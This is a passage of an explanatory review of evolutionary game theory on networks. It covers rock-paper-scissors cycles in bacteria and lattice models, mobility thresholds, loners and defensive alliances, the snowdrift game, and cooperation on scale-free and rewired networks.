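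The flask does not exactly match the neutral loops of the well-mixed equation. The team's simulation of a well-mixed population lost the sensitive strain quickly, without a long drift through many cycles. The experiment also provides little evidence about the longer term. The team stopped it after a week because sensitive bacteria had begun to mutate into new resistant ones, which the model did not allow for.

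Later experiments gave mixed results. Benjamin Kirkup and Riley reported a similar cycle in the intestines of mice in 2004, but The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* noted that others were not yet convinced. In *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, the strains met the conditions for a cycle in three different growth media, yet the researchers saw neither clear cycles nor long-term coexistence in their small 3D-printed reactors. Their simulations suggest that the toxin spread too quickly. If so, sustaining the cycle requires toxins that act locally as well as bacteria that stay in place. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, adds that producers on a surface gain exclusive access to the space their toxin clears, whereas in a well-mixed environment they share this benefit with bacteria that don't make the toxin.

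Researchers have also engineered a rock-paper-scissors cycle in *E. coli*. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, they gave each of three strains a different toxin and immunity to the toxin of the strain it was meant to beat. According to Bazeia and colleagues, the weakest strain had the advantage, as the theory predicts.

### How much movement coexistence can withstand

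Few real populations stay as still as Tainaka's players, since bacteria swim and animals migrate. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) asked how much individuals can move before the species stop coexisting. They used Robert May and Warren Leonard's 1975 model, in which killing and reproduction are separate steps. A predator kills a neighbouring prey and leaves an empty site, which any neighbour can later fill with its offspring. Individuals also swap places with neighbours or move into empty sites. Without space, this model is less stable than the neutral loops, because the population spirals outwards and comes ever closer to consisting of a single species.

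The outcome depends on the mobility M, which is twice the swap rate divided by the number of sites. M is proportional to the share of the habitat that one individual explores in a unit of time. When killing and reproduction both had a rate of 1, all three species coexisted if M was below (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. Above this value, one species took over, and each was equally likely to survive. The team estimated the threshold from simulations on lattices of 400 to 40,000 sites, checking whether two species had died out after as many generations as there were sites. On larger lattices, the extinction probability rose more abruptly from near zero to near one as M increased.

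Because M is relative to the size of the habitat, the same swap rate can allow coexistence in a large habitat and end it in a small one. The threshold is about 2 swaps for each killing or reproduction event that an individual attempts on a 100 × 100 lattice, and about 225 on a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice. Random partners can be any distance apart, and if they make up more than 17% of encounters in Tainaka's model, coexistence ends however large the lattice is.

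Below the threshold, the species form rotating spirals, which are much smoother than the patterns in Tainaka's model. The size of the spirals, measured as the distance between successive arms, grows as the square root of the mobility M. Reichenbach and colleagues found that coexistence fails when the spirals outgrow the lattice. The critical spiral size, as a fraction of the lattice, is the same for all rates of killing and reproduction, although the critical mobility varies with them. The 2014 review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* gives the same account of the threshold.

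The team also converted the threshold into laboratory units. For a dish about 10 cm wide, with an area of roughly 10¹⁰ square micrometres, and *E. coli* that go through about ten generations a day, the critical mobility is about 500 square micrometres per second. Swimming *E. coli* can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second in very soft agar, but firmer agar slows them considerably. An experimenter could therefore in principle cross the threshold by changing only the firmness of the agar.

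Bazeia, Bongestab and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying scale-free behaviors in Rock-Paper-Scissors Models as a function of Mobility*, averaged 1,000 simulations on a lattice of a million sites for each value of the mobility M. The typical size of the patterns grew as M to the power 0.49, close to the square-root law. This held only above a mobility of about 10⁻⁵, since slower individuals do not form visible spirals. The average lifespan grew in direct proportion to M, but much of that growth probably comes from the set-up. The probabilities of moving, reproducing and killing add up to one, so individuals that move more often make fewer attempts to kill.

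Mobility is hard to observe in the field, where researchers more often have counts of each species over time. Palmero, Bongestab and Marwan (2025), in *Investigating Mobility in Spatial Biodiversity Models through Recurrence Quantification Analysis*, therefore tried to infer mobility from abundance. They recorded how often, and for how long, a species' abundance returned to earlier values, and compared these statistics across many simulated populations. The statistics differed measurably with mobility, even within the range where all three species survive. They have shown this only for simulated data, on a lattice of a million sites.

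### When the neighbours affect a fight

In most of these models, only the two individuals in an encounter affect its outcome. Ecologists speak of a higher-order interaction when others nearby affect it too. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating biodiversity through higher-order interactions and intraspecific competition in rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, added fights between members of the same species to the mobility model. These fights happen at a rate of

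0.1 × exp(δρ/6)

where ρ is the amount of food on the six sites around the pair. At δ = 0, the surroundings have no effect. The more negative δ is, the less often members of a species fight where food is plentiful. With δ = −1 and food on all six sites, the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.037.

Making δ more negative produced narrower spirals but lowered the mobility at which species died out. All three species survived at M = 10⁻⁵ and M = 10⁻⁴ for every δ tested, and only one survived at M = 10⁻³. The shift occurred in between. (These values are not directly comparable with the 2007 threshold, because Du and colleagues' formula gives four times as many swaps for the same M.)

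If species die out when spirals outgrow the lattice, narrower spirals should withstand more movement, so the lower threshold is puzzling. The threshold may be lower because a more negative δ also reduces the total amount of fighting within each species. Du and colleagues found separately that extinction at M = 10⁻⁴ was likely when the basic rate of such fights was low and almost never happened when it was above 0.5. A comparison with a constant rate of fighting that has the same average would separate this effect from that of the neighbours.

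By contrast, the three-player encounters in the 2019 model made extinction less likely in a well-mixed population, and a 2025 paper that shares two authors with Du and colleagues' study reported that higher-order interactions helped the species persist. Whether such interactions protect a cycle seems to depend on which encounters they change.

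## Cycles in cooperation games and alliances among many strategies, 2000 to 2007

Some cooperation games produce a cycle like the one built into the rules of rock-paper-scissors, even though their payoffs contain no such cycle. The best-studied example is the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, in which players may also refuse to play. A player who refuses is called a loner. Loners and anyone paired with them earn a small fixed payoff σ, between 0 and 1.

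| | Meets cooperator | Meets defector | Meets loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 1 | 0 | σ |
| Defector earns | T | 0 | σ |
| Loner earns | σ | σ | σ |

A loner always earns exactly as much as its partner, so it neither wins nor loses an encounter. The cycle comes from what the players earn from their other neighbours. Suppose everyone has four neighbours and σ is 0.3:

- A loner among defectors earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The defectors beside it earn 0.3 each, so they tend to copy it.
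- Two adjacent cooperators among loners earn 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 each, so the loners around them, who earn about 1.2, tend to copy them. A single cooperator would earn 1.2 and have no advantage.
- A defector among cooperators spreads as it does without loners, by earning 4T against their 3.

In a well-mixed population, only loners remain in the end. Defectors earn more than cooperators as long as some players cooperate, so the share of cooperators among participants keeps falling. Cooperators earn more than loners only while that share is above σ, and defectors only while it is above σ/T. With σ = 0.3 and T = 1.5, loners earn more than both once fewer than 20% of participants cooperate. A population that starts with mostly loners can go through a burst of cooperation and then one of defection before everyone becomes a loner.

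### Loners on lattices and random graphs

In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, Szabó and Hauert (2002) simulated this game on a square lattice and a random regular graph, both of degree 4. They used the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 and kept σ at 0.3.

On the square lattice without loners, cooperators die out once the temptation to defect, T, reaches a threshold of at most 1.08. With loners, they survive at any temptation, according to Szabó and Fáth. Different parts of the lattice cycle out of step, which keeps the overall shares steady, as in rock-paper-scissors. Loners die out if T is below 1.0262, because there are then too few defectors for them to invade. Above that value, raising T increases the share of loners and reduces the share of defectors. Defectors invade cooperators faster, which benefits the loners that invade defectors, just as paper benefits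 when rock invades scissors faster.

The option to stay out also raises the population's average payoff. On the lattice, players earned more on average than a loner does, but far less than if everyone had cooperated. Average payoffs were lower on the random graph, where cooperators form clusters less easily.

The random graph also turned the steady shares into oscillations. The table gives the values of T at which the outcome changes.

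| Change as T rises | Square lattice | Random regular graph | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loners begin to survive | 1.0262 | 1.0386 | 1.0485 |
| The whole population begins to oscillate | Never | 1.485 | 1.467 |
| Swings grow until a strategy dies out | Never | About 1.82 | About 1.85 |

Cooperators usually die out first, and loners then replace the defectors. At T = 1.8, close to the last threshold, about 87% of runs with a million players ended with only loners and 13% with only defectors.

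The pair approximation is much more accurate here than in the two-strategy game at low noise or in rock-paper-scissors. Szabó and Fáth suggest that it fails mainly when one strategy is rare, which seldom happens when loners keep the cycle going. But the oscillations it predicts never occur on the lattice.

According to Szabó and Fáth, oscillations start when about 10% of the links are random. Szabó and Vukov (2004), in *Cooperation for volunteering and partially random partnerships*, found that this threshold depends on the temptation, T. In their version of the game, a cooperator who meets a defector loses 0.1 instead of earning nothing. With only 3% of the links rewired, oscillations began at T = 1.38. When they instead left the lattice intact and replaced 3% of partners with random ones at each step, oscillations began at T = 1.20.

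The game is much more sensitive to such temporary partners than rock-paper-scissors is. At T = 1.5, oscillations began with 1.1% random partners, and above 2.1% they grew until only one strategy was left. The threshold for that outcome in Tainaka's model is 17%.

The oscillations don't depend on rewiring or on the Fermi rule. *Spatial prisoner's dilemma game with volunteering in Newman-Watts small-world networks* adds long-distance links to a lattice without removing any, and Szabó and Fáth report that it found similar behaviour under a different update rule.

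### Tit-for-tat, and an experiment with students

Tit-for-tat can take the loner's place in the cycle. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first with each partner, then repeats that partner's last move. It resists exploitation, so it can invade defectors. The cycle closes only if unconditional cooperators have some advantage over tit-for-tat. Otherwise, the population ends as a mixture of the two. One possible advantage is that unconditional cooperators don't need to keep track of partners' moves, which reduces a tit-for-tat player's payoff.

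The indirect effect also appears in cooperation games. In a model from 2000, Szabó and colleagues randomly turned some tit-for-tat players into unconditional cooperators. The defectors benefited because they had more cooperators to exploit.

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, looked for the loner cycle among people. They divided 280 students into 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six members of a group, who could take a safe €1.25 or join a public goods game. Those who joined decided whether to pay €1.25 into a pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it equally among everyone who had joined.

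Each euro paid in returns only 60 cents to the person who paid it if all six join, but €1.20 if three join. Loners make contributing worthwhile by shrinking the group, which is why the public goods version can keep cycling even in a well-mixed population. A group of two cannot shrink without ending the game.

For the first seven rounds, the students saw invented results in which one strategy was the most common. In round eight, their choices shifted as the theory predicts: most often to staying out if defection had appeared most common, to cooperation if staying out had, and to defection if cooperation had. In the 50 rounds from round eight on, the students saw real results, and the most common strategy changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite one.

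Players chose to stay out about a third of the time, while the model predicted at least 42%. Among those who joined, 43% cooperated, slightly more than the predicted 38%. The computer drew the players at random, so the experiment is evidence that the cycle occurs among people, but it did not test the effect of a network.

### Odd and even cycles

Cycles can include more than three strategies. In one example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat replaces defectors, a more forgiving version replaces strict tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators replace the forgiving players, and defectors invade the cooperators.

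Another four-step cycle arises when players carry a visible tag, such as red or blue. Tolerant players help everyone, and intolerant players help only those with their own tag. If intolerant reds dominate and some of them become tolerant, intolerant blues spread because they receive help from the tolerant reds without returning it. The same then happens with the colours reversed. On a lattice, Traulsen and colleagues found large red and blue territories of tolerant players, with intolerant players along the borders.

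To study such cycles in general, researchers use a simple model in which species 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and so on, until the last beats 1. All other pairs are neutral, so nothing happens when they meet. With four species, the neutral pairs are 1 and 3, and 2 and 4.

When one species in a cycle starts to invade its prey faster, the effect on that species depends on whether the number of species is odd or even. Suppose species 1 starts to invade species 2 faster in a four-species cycle. Species 2 declines, so its prey, species 3, grows and reduces species 4. Because species 4 preys on species 1, its decline reinforces species 1's original advantage. In a cycle of three or five species, the indirect effect works against that advantage.

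For five species, the well-mixed equations predict that doubling this one invasion rate leaves species 1, 2 and 4 with 14% each and species 3 and 5 with 29% each. Lattice simulations by Sato and colleagues in 2002 agreed fairly well with this prediction, and species 1 ended up the rarest even though the change seemed to favor it.

In the equations for four species, even the slightest advantage for species 1 eliminates species 2 and 4. Sato and colleagues' simulations seemed to confirm this, but they had changed the rate in steps of 20%. Szabó and Fáth used finer steps and found that all four species coexist on the square lattice if the altered rate is between about 0.86 and 1.18 times the others. Spatial structure therefore allows an even cycle to survive small differences in rates.

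In *Phase Transitions in Systems of Interacting Species*, Ifti and Bergersen (2014) modeled a four-species cycle with migration. They found one regime in which chance led either species 1 and 3 or species 2 and 4 to take over, and another in which all four survived for very long times.

In *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities*, Murdie, Abrams and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when a three-species cycle gradually becomes a four-species one. In their well-mixed model, each species can survive alone, but one competitor harms it with strength α. In the pure three-species cycle with α above 2, the species take turns dominating for longer and longer periods. In the pure four-species cycle with α above 1, one of the two neutral pairs wins, depending on the starting point.

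To connect the two cases, Murdie and colleagues started with a three-species cycle and a fourth species that harmed none of them. They then replaced a growing share of the competition that one member of the cycle faced from its old competitor with competition from the newcomer. At α = 1.5, all four species coexist until about 52% of the competition has been replaced. Between 52% and 78%, there are stable states with three species, which exist in neither of the pure cycles. Beyond 78%, only a neutral pair can persist. For α between about 2.77 and 3, there is also a narrow range in which the populations oscillate regularly. A community that gains a competitor may therefore pass through several kinds of behaviour before only a neutral pair remains.

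### When the pattern freezes

As the number of species grows, a larger share of neighbours are neutral towards each other. In a random starting pattern, two thirds of neighbouring pairs can fight when there are three species, but only one seventh can when there are 14. Above some number of species, the fighting stops altogether and leaves a frozen patchwork.

A chain freezes when it has five or more species. *Spatial organization in cyclic Lotka-Volterra systems* explains why. In a frozen chain, neighbours of different species must be neutral, meaning that neither can invade the other. With three species, no two are neutral. With four, a frozen chain could contain only species 1 and 3 or only 2 and 4. A large chain that starts with equal shares cannot reach either state, because each species keeps a quarter of the sites. With five, the sequence 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 can repeat along the chain with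 only neutral neighbours.

In *Fixation in a cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, Frachebourg and Krapivsky (1998) used the pair approximation to estimate the threshold number of species on other lattices. For a lattice with k neighbours per site, the threshold is about 4.56 × (k − 1), rounded up. This gives 5 on a chain, 14 on the square lattice and 23 on the cubic lattice.

Their simulations agreed for the square lattice. With 13 species, some small lattices froze by chance, but those at least 256 sites wide typically stayed active. With 14, every lattice froze, up to the largest they tried, 2,048 × 2,048 sites. This shows only that the threshold is at least 14, because a larger lattice might stay active.

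The result depends on the network and the update rule. *Fixation in cyclically competing species on a directed graph with quenched disorder* (2014) derives a different condition for a random graph with one-way links, where the pattern freezes when the number of species exceeds the graph's connectivity. It also notes an earlier proof that the pattern never freezes on two-dimensional lattices with deterministic updating, however many species there are.

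### Neutral species that protect each other

In the well-mixed version of the simple four-species model, the species' shares follow closed loops and neither neutral pair wins. On the lattice, a pair can win if its members mix. Szabó and Fáth describe a version in which neutral neighbours swap places with a given probability each time they are selected.

Without swaps, species 1 and 3 mostly occupy separate patches. If species 4 enters a patch of species 1, there is no species 3 nearby to stop it. Swaps mix the two species, and an attack then goes differently:

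1. An individual of species 4 takes a site from species 1, inside a territory that species 1 and 3 share.
2. The intruder now has new neighbours. If the mixture is even and random, the chance that at least one of the three neighbours on its far sides belongs to species 3 is 7/8.
3. Species 3 beats species 4, so this neighbour can retake the site before the intruder spreads.
4. If species 2 attacks species 3, a neighbouring member of species 1 retakes the site in the same way.

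Szabó and Fáth call such a group a defensive alliance. Species 2 and 4 can form one too. Each species only invades its usual prey, so neither alliance requires intention or recognition.

The outcome changes abruptly at a swap probability of 0.02662, or about one swap for every 38 neutral pairs the model picks. Below this value, all four species coexist, each holding a quarter of the sites. Above it, the typical width of the two alliances' territories grows as the square root of time until one alliance holds the whole lattice. All four species still fight along the borders between territories, and these border regions supply the two allies in each alliance in equal numbers, which keeps them equally common.

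Researchers can locate the threshold by setting up stripes of the four-species pattern next to stripes of an alliance and measuring how fast the border moves. Below the threshold, the four-species pattern advances, but it slows as swaps become more frequent and stops at the threshold. Approximations based on two or four sites miss the transition, and a nine-site cluster is needed to reproduce it even roughly.

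Individuals can also mix by jumping into empty sites instead of swapping places, as in *Phase transition and selection in a four-species cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (Szabó and Sznaider, 2004). In that model, alliances took over when more than 6.23% of the sites were empty. In longer cycles, the odd-numbered species form one alliance and the even-numbered species form the other. These alliances need less mixing, with the critical swap probability falling to 0.0065 for six species and 0.0028 for eight.

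### Alliances that chase their own members

In 2001, Szabó and Czárán described alliances that need no mixing, in which three species keep outsiders out by beating one another in a cycle. *Defensive alliances in spatial models of cyclical population interactions* explains that an intruder attacking one member soon meets that member's usual predator, which is close by. If this predator also beats the intruder, the intruder disappears. The protection depends on the species' arrangement in space, since the well-mixed equations predict oscillations instead. Szabó and Fáth cite 2005 work by Kim and colleagues in which rewiring enough links prevented these alliances from forming.

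Szabó (2005), in *Competing associations in six-species predator-prey models*, let both forms of protection compete. Each of six species, numbered 0 to 5, had two predators, two prey and one neutral partner. In one such food web, small changes in the swap probability altered the survivors three times:

| Swap probability | Survivors |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0616 | Species 1, 3 and 5, in a cycle |
| 0.0616 to 0.0655 | One neutral pair |
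| 0.0655 to 0.0737 | All six species |
| Above 0.0737 | Species 0, 2 and 4, in a cycle |

In another of the food webs, all six species survive because groups of species replace one another in a cycle. Mixing turns a four-species pattern into territories of neutral pairs. A fifth or sixth species that preys on both members of a pair then invades that pair's territory. The invader's predators follow, and the four-species pattern forms again. This happens only in a limited range of swap probabilities, which ends at 0.0581.

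*Emerging solutions from the battle of defensive alliances* (2023) studies a contest between a pair of species that swap places and a four-species cycle, with the attacks between the two sides evenly balanced. Those attacks create four new three-species cycles with members from both sides, so even a contest between two alliances can involve other groups.

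## Snowdrift games, hubs and changing ties, 2004 to 2009

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators die out in a well-mixed population, so a network cannot lower the long-run level of cooperation. The snowdrift game is a more revealing test because its cooperators and defectors coexist in a well-mixed population, and a network can either raise or lower the share of cooperators. In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* that a lattice often lowers it.

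They set R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, and varied only the cost ratio r. This ratio is c/(2b − c), where b is the value of getting home and c is the cost of clearing the road. If b = 1.5 and c = 1, r is 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − r.

On the lattice, players used a form of proportional imitation in which each player considers all its neighbours instead of just one. The lattice held more cooperators than the well-mixed population when r was low, but fewer when r was medium or high. At the highest values of r, cooperators died out on the lattice, although a well-mixed population would have kept some.

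### Branches instead of blocks

The payoffs on a lattice with four neighbours per player show why.

| Player | Payoff | At r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defector with one cooperating neighbour | 1 + r | 1.5 |
| Cooperator at the tip of a branch (one cooperating neighbour) | 4 − 3r | 2.5 |
| Cooperator on a flat edge (three cooperating neighbours) | 4 − r | 3.5 |
| Cooperator with four cooperating neighbours | 4 | 4 |
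| Defector in a gap (three cooperating neighbours) | 3 + 3r | 4.5 |

At r = 0.5, a cooperator at the tip of a branch earns more than the defector in front of it, so the branch tends to grow. But a defector in a gap between branches earns more than any cooperator can, so the gaps don't fill in. The cooperators end up in thin branches, where nearly all of them are next to defectors.

In the prisoner's dilemma, S is −r instead of 1 − r. A cooperator at the tip of a branch then earns only 1 − 3r, less than the 1 + r earned by the defector in front of it, so branches shrink. A cooperator on a flat edge earns 3 − r and can advance if r is below 1. Cooperators therefore survive only in compact blocks.

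Hauert's website of interactive simulations, EvoLudo, shows the process starting from a broad stripe of cooperators. In the snowdrift game, the stripe first grows branches into the defectors' territory, and some branches break off. Once the edge is irregular, defectors invade the stripe and reduce it to a skeleton. Even single cooperators can persist, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

In *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary published with the result, Taylor and Day (2004) noted that the clusters change shape at the border between the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma, where the cost of clearing the road alone equals the value of getting home. They found the transition perplexing.

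### Three games under several rules

According to EvoLudo, the result is very robust, holding with both simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating and on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices. However, it depends on how players copy. In 1996, Timothy Killingback and Doebeli had studied an equivalent game on a lattice and found more cooperation than in a well-mixed population.

In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) traced the contradiction to the update rule. Killingback and Doebeli's players imitated the best, as Nowak and May's did, while Hauert and Doebeli's used a form of proportional imitation. Roca and colleagues also doubted that the snowdrift payoffs alone could explain the loss of cooperation. Nowak and May's weak prisoner's dilemma lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, and the payoffs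 change continuously across that border. When Roca and colleagues kept the update rule the same, the lattice's effect also changed continuously there.

Their study covered 1,681 games, with R = 1, P = 0, S between −1 and 1 and T between 0 and 2. They simulated each game 100 times with 10,000 players, on lattices and on random regular graphs of the same degree. The table compares the eight-neighbour lattice with a well-mixed population.

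| Update rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Hardly any change | Less cooperation | Much more cooperation |
| Copy oneself or a neighbour in proportion to payoff | Hardly any change | Little change | Somewhat more cooperation |
| Imitate the best | More cooperation | More cooperation | Almost full cooperation |

The stag hunt was the only game in which structure increased cooperation under every update rule. The result for the prisoner's dilemma seems to conflict with earlier lattice studies because most of those used the weak version, in which exploited cooperators lose nothing. Even in that version, cooperators survived under the Fermi rule only if T was at most about 1.08, a small part of the range that Roca and colleagues covered. An earlier comparison by Hauert had found a more general benefit, but Roca and colleagues criticised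 it for stopping its simulations after 48 rounds, whereas they ran theirs for 10,000.

The lattice's effect on cooperation was similar to that of a random regular graph unless the lattice contained triangles. It has none with four neighbours per player, but with six or eight, about 40% of the possible triangles exist, and its effect was much larger. Small-world versions of the lattices, which keep most of the triangles, gave nearly the same outcomes. In a stag hunt, as in the prisoner's dilemma at low noise, triangles help cooperation by linking new cooperators to others.

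Roca and colleagues suggest why proportional imitation has opposite effects in the two games. If players have more cooperators around them than the population average, cooperators in a stag hunt can pass their threshold locally even when the population is below it. In the snowdrift game, the two strategies earn the same once the local share of cooperators reaches the well-mixed equilibrium, and the share in the whole population is then lower. This argument is only a sketch and can apply only to some players, such as those at the edges of clusters, because on a regular network the average local share over all players always equals the global share.

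Under weak selection, there is an exact way to see the role of the update rule. Ohtsuki and Nowak's correction for large random regular graphs adds an amount Δ to S and subtracts it from T. With Hauert and Doebeli's payoffs, the equilibrium share of cooperators becomes 1 − r + Δ, where

- Δ = (1 − 2r)/(k − 2) for pairwise comparison
- Δ = (k + 1 − 2r)/((k + 1)(k − 2)) for death-birth updating

With four neighbours, the predicted shares of cooperators are:

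| Cost ratio r | Well-mixed | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 10% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 42% |

Pairwise comparison reproduces Hauert and Doebeli's pattern. It raises cooperation at low r, lowers it at high r and eliminates it when r is higher still. Death-birth updating raises cooperation at every value of r.

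In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* (2005), players switch to the best reply to their neighbours instead of copying them. The lattice again raised cooperation in one range of T and lowered it in another, but Roca and colleagues point out that these ranges were the reverse of those Hauert and Doebeli found.

Sicardi, Fort and colleagues (2008) found in *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* that leaving some sites empty and letting players move at random could remove the lattice's obstacles to cooperation in the snowdrift game and raise cooperation further in the other two games. Researchers still often cite the 2004 finding without these conditions. For example, *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) treats it as known that spatial structure inhibits cooperation in the snowdrift game.

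### Cooperators as hubs

In all these comparisons, every player had the same number of neighbours. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco dropped that condition in 2005 and simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks with an average degree of 4. Players used proportional imitation and added up their payoffs from all neighbours. Cooperators were in the majority for every T between 1 and 2, whereas on the four-neighbour lattice most favourable to cooperation they died out at T = 1.5.

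Szabó and Fáth explain the mechanism with two linked hubs, one cooperating and one defecting. Each has 49 other neighbours, half of whom cooperate at the start, and T is 1.5. The cooperating hub earns 24.5, and the defecting hub earns 1.5 × (24.5 + 1) = 38.25. Both earn far more than their neighbours with only a few links, who therefore tend to copy whichever hub they are linked to. The defecting hub's payoff then falls because it earns nothing from neighbours who have become defectors, while the cooperating hub's payoff rises with each neighbour who switches to cooperation.

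The table shows the hubs' payoffs if the two neighbourhoods change at the same speed.

| Cooperators around the cooperating hub | Cooperators around the defecting hub | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 24.5 | 38.3 |
| 60% | 40% | 29.4 | 30.9 |
| 70% | 30% | 34.3 | 23.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 44.1 | 8.9 |

The cooperating hub earns more than the defecting hub once about 61% of its small neighbours cooperate. Before then, it could switch to defection, but only by comparing itself with the defecting hub. That hub is one of its 50 neighbours, so if it picks a neighbour at random, it makes this comparison in only 2% of its updates. Small neighbours have fewer players to choose from, so they compare themselves with their hub much more often. Once the cooperating hub earns more, the defecting hub is likely to switch instead.

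Szabó and Fáth checked this with 1,000 simulated runs. To represent the rest of the network, they let the small neighbours also copy one another at random with probability 0.1. The cooperating hub still overtook the defecting one, but they note that the mechanism fails if this outside influence is too strong.

The simulations on full networks support this explanation. Cooperation was most common on nodes with many neighbours, and it collapsed when Santos and colleagues removed the links between hubs. It also rose with the average degree, whereas on regular networks more neighbours usually make cooperation harder. Cooperation was highest on Dorogovtsev and colleagues' network, which also has many triangles. Scale-free networks raised cooperation in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt too, so not every network structure reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game as lattices do.

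### When having many neighbours stops paying

The mechanism depends on hubs earning more than other players because they play more games. In 2005, Wu, Xu and Wang tested this in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* by dividing each player's payoff by its number of neighbours. In the two-hub example, the cooperating hub would then start with a payoff of 24.5/50 = 0.49. A defector linked only to that hub would earn 1.5, so the hub would be likely to copy the defector rather than the reverse.

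With 10,000 players and an average degree of 4, Wu and colleagues reproduced Santos and Pacheco's high levels of cooperation when they used total payoffs. With average payoffs and the same rule, cooperators survived, but only in very small numbers when T was above 1.4. Under the Fermi rule with low noise, they died out at a threshold that depended on the noise level. Results on a random regular graph were broadly similar, so scale-free networks had no clear advantage with average payoffs.

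Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, kept total payoffs but subtracted a cost h for each of a player's links. Like any constant added to every payoff in the game, this cost matters only where players differ in degree. At h = 0.6, the cooperating hub in the example would start with 24.5 − 30 = −5.5, while a defector linked only to the hub would earn 0.9.

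Masuda compared scale-free networks of 5,000 players with random regular graphs, both with an average degree of 8:

| Cost per link h | Where the scale-free network has more cooperators |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Across the range of T, as without a cost |
| 0.3 | T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

When costs were high (h of 2 or more), the apparent advantage of scale-free networks was temporary. About half the players still cooperated after 5,000 generations, whatever the value of T, but half had cooperated at the start. Players with few links could keep their first strategy for more than 300,000 generations because they lost less than everyone else.

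*Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, a 2009 reply, concerned a different cost, that of contributing to public goods games. Each player plays a two-player game with every neighbour, and a cooperator either contributes a fixed amount to each game or divides one fixed amount among all its games. If each game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and splits the result equally, a player gets back 75 cents of each euro it contributes. A hub with 50 links then loses 12.50 euros by contributing 1 euro to every game, but only 25 cents by dividing 1 euro among them. Cooperation on scale-free networks was far higher when cooperators divided a fixed amount among their games.

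This shows that Santos and Pacheco's assumption could understate the advantage of hubs, but it doesn't address Masuda's objection, because his cost applies to defectors as well as cooperators and rises with every link. The right assumption depends on what a link represents. Adding up payoffs suits a trader who profits from each customer, while dividing them is more reasonable for someone who spreads a fixed amount of time over their contacts.

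Unequal influence may matter more than unequal degree. Szabó and Fáth cite simulations in which cooperation increased because players differed in how readily others copied them. In such models, an influential player can lead its neighbourhood as a hub does. But Kim and colleagues found in 2002 that cooperation could drop sharply when a single influential player switched to defection.

Later simulations further limited the case for hubs. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, found that large networks needed some inequality in degree, but a moderate amount worked best. Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, found that, under a different update rule, random and small-world networks could support more cooperation than scale-free ones. They concluded that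 unequal degrees may be neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread cooperation. Their work was partly a response to an experiment with people, *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### Players who cut their ties

In the models so far, the network stays fixed while players change strategy, but people also drop contacts and find new ones. Martín Zimmermann, Víctor Eguíluz and colleagues began modelling this in 2000. Their players start on a random graph, play the weak prisoner's dilemma and all imitate their highest-scoring neighbour simultaneously. A player that copies a defector then, with probability p, replaces its link to that defector with one to a random player.

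A link between two defectors gives both a payoff of zero, so a defector loses nothing by cutting it and earns T if its new partner cooperates. Under this rule, cooperators can gain links but never lose them. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses nothing when it gains a defecting neighbour, and that neighbour may later copy its strategy. In the donation game, the cooperator would lose c to that neighbour in every round, so the weak prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable to this mechanism.

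With 10,000 players, the model ended either with only defectors or in a frozen pattern of mostly cooperators and isolated defectors. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperation in the second case was as high as on Santos and Pacheco's scale-free networks across the whole range of T. Rewiring had also created hubs, most of them cooperators, although the initial network had almost none. If one of these hubs suddenly changed strategy, it could set off large cascades of changes in both strategies and links.

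Leaving a partner can also increase cooperation without rewiring, as in a 2004 model by Athena Aktipis in which players walked away after a partner defected. In a 2007 model by Biely and colleagues, players could create and remove links according to the payoffs they expected. For some parameters, both the share of cooperators and the number of links oscillated.

Researchers can easily build the answer into a coevolutionary model, one in which something besides strategies evolves. Perc and Szolnoki (2009), in their review *Coevolutionary games*, consider this perhaps the field's biggest challenge. For example, a rule that cooperators link only to cooperators would favour cooperation directly, so the success of cooperation would explain little.

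In 2006, Santos, Pacheco and Tom Lenaerts varied how quickly players changed their links. They measured this speed by W, the ratio of a strategy's typical lifetime to a link's, with W = 0 meaning a fixed network. As they raised W from 0 to 3, cooperators took over in a wider range of prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts.

### Fast relinking as a different game

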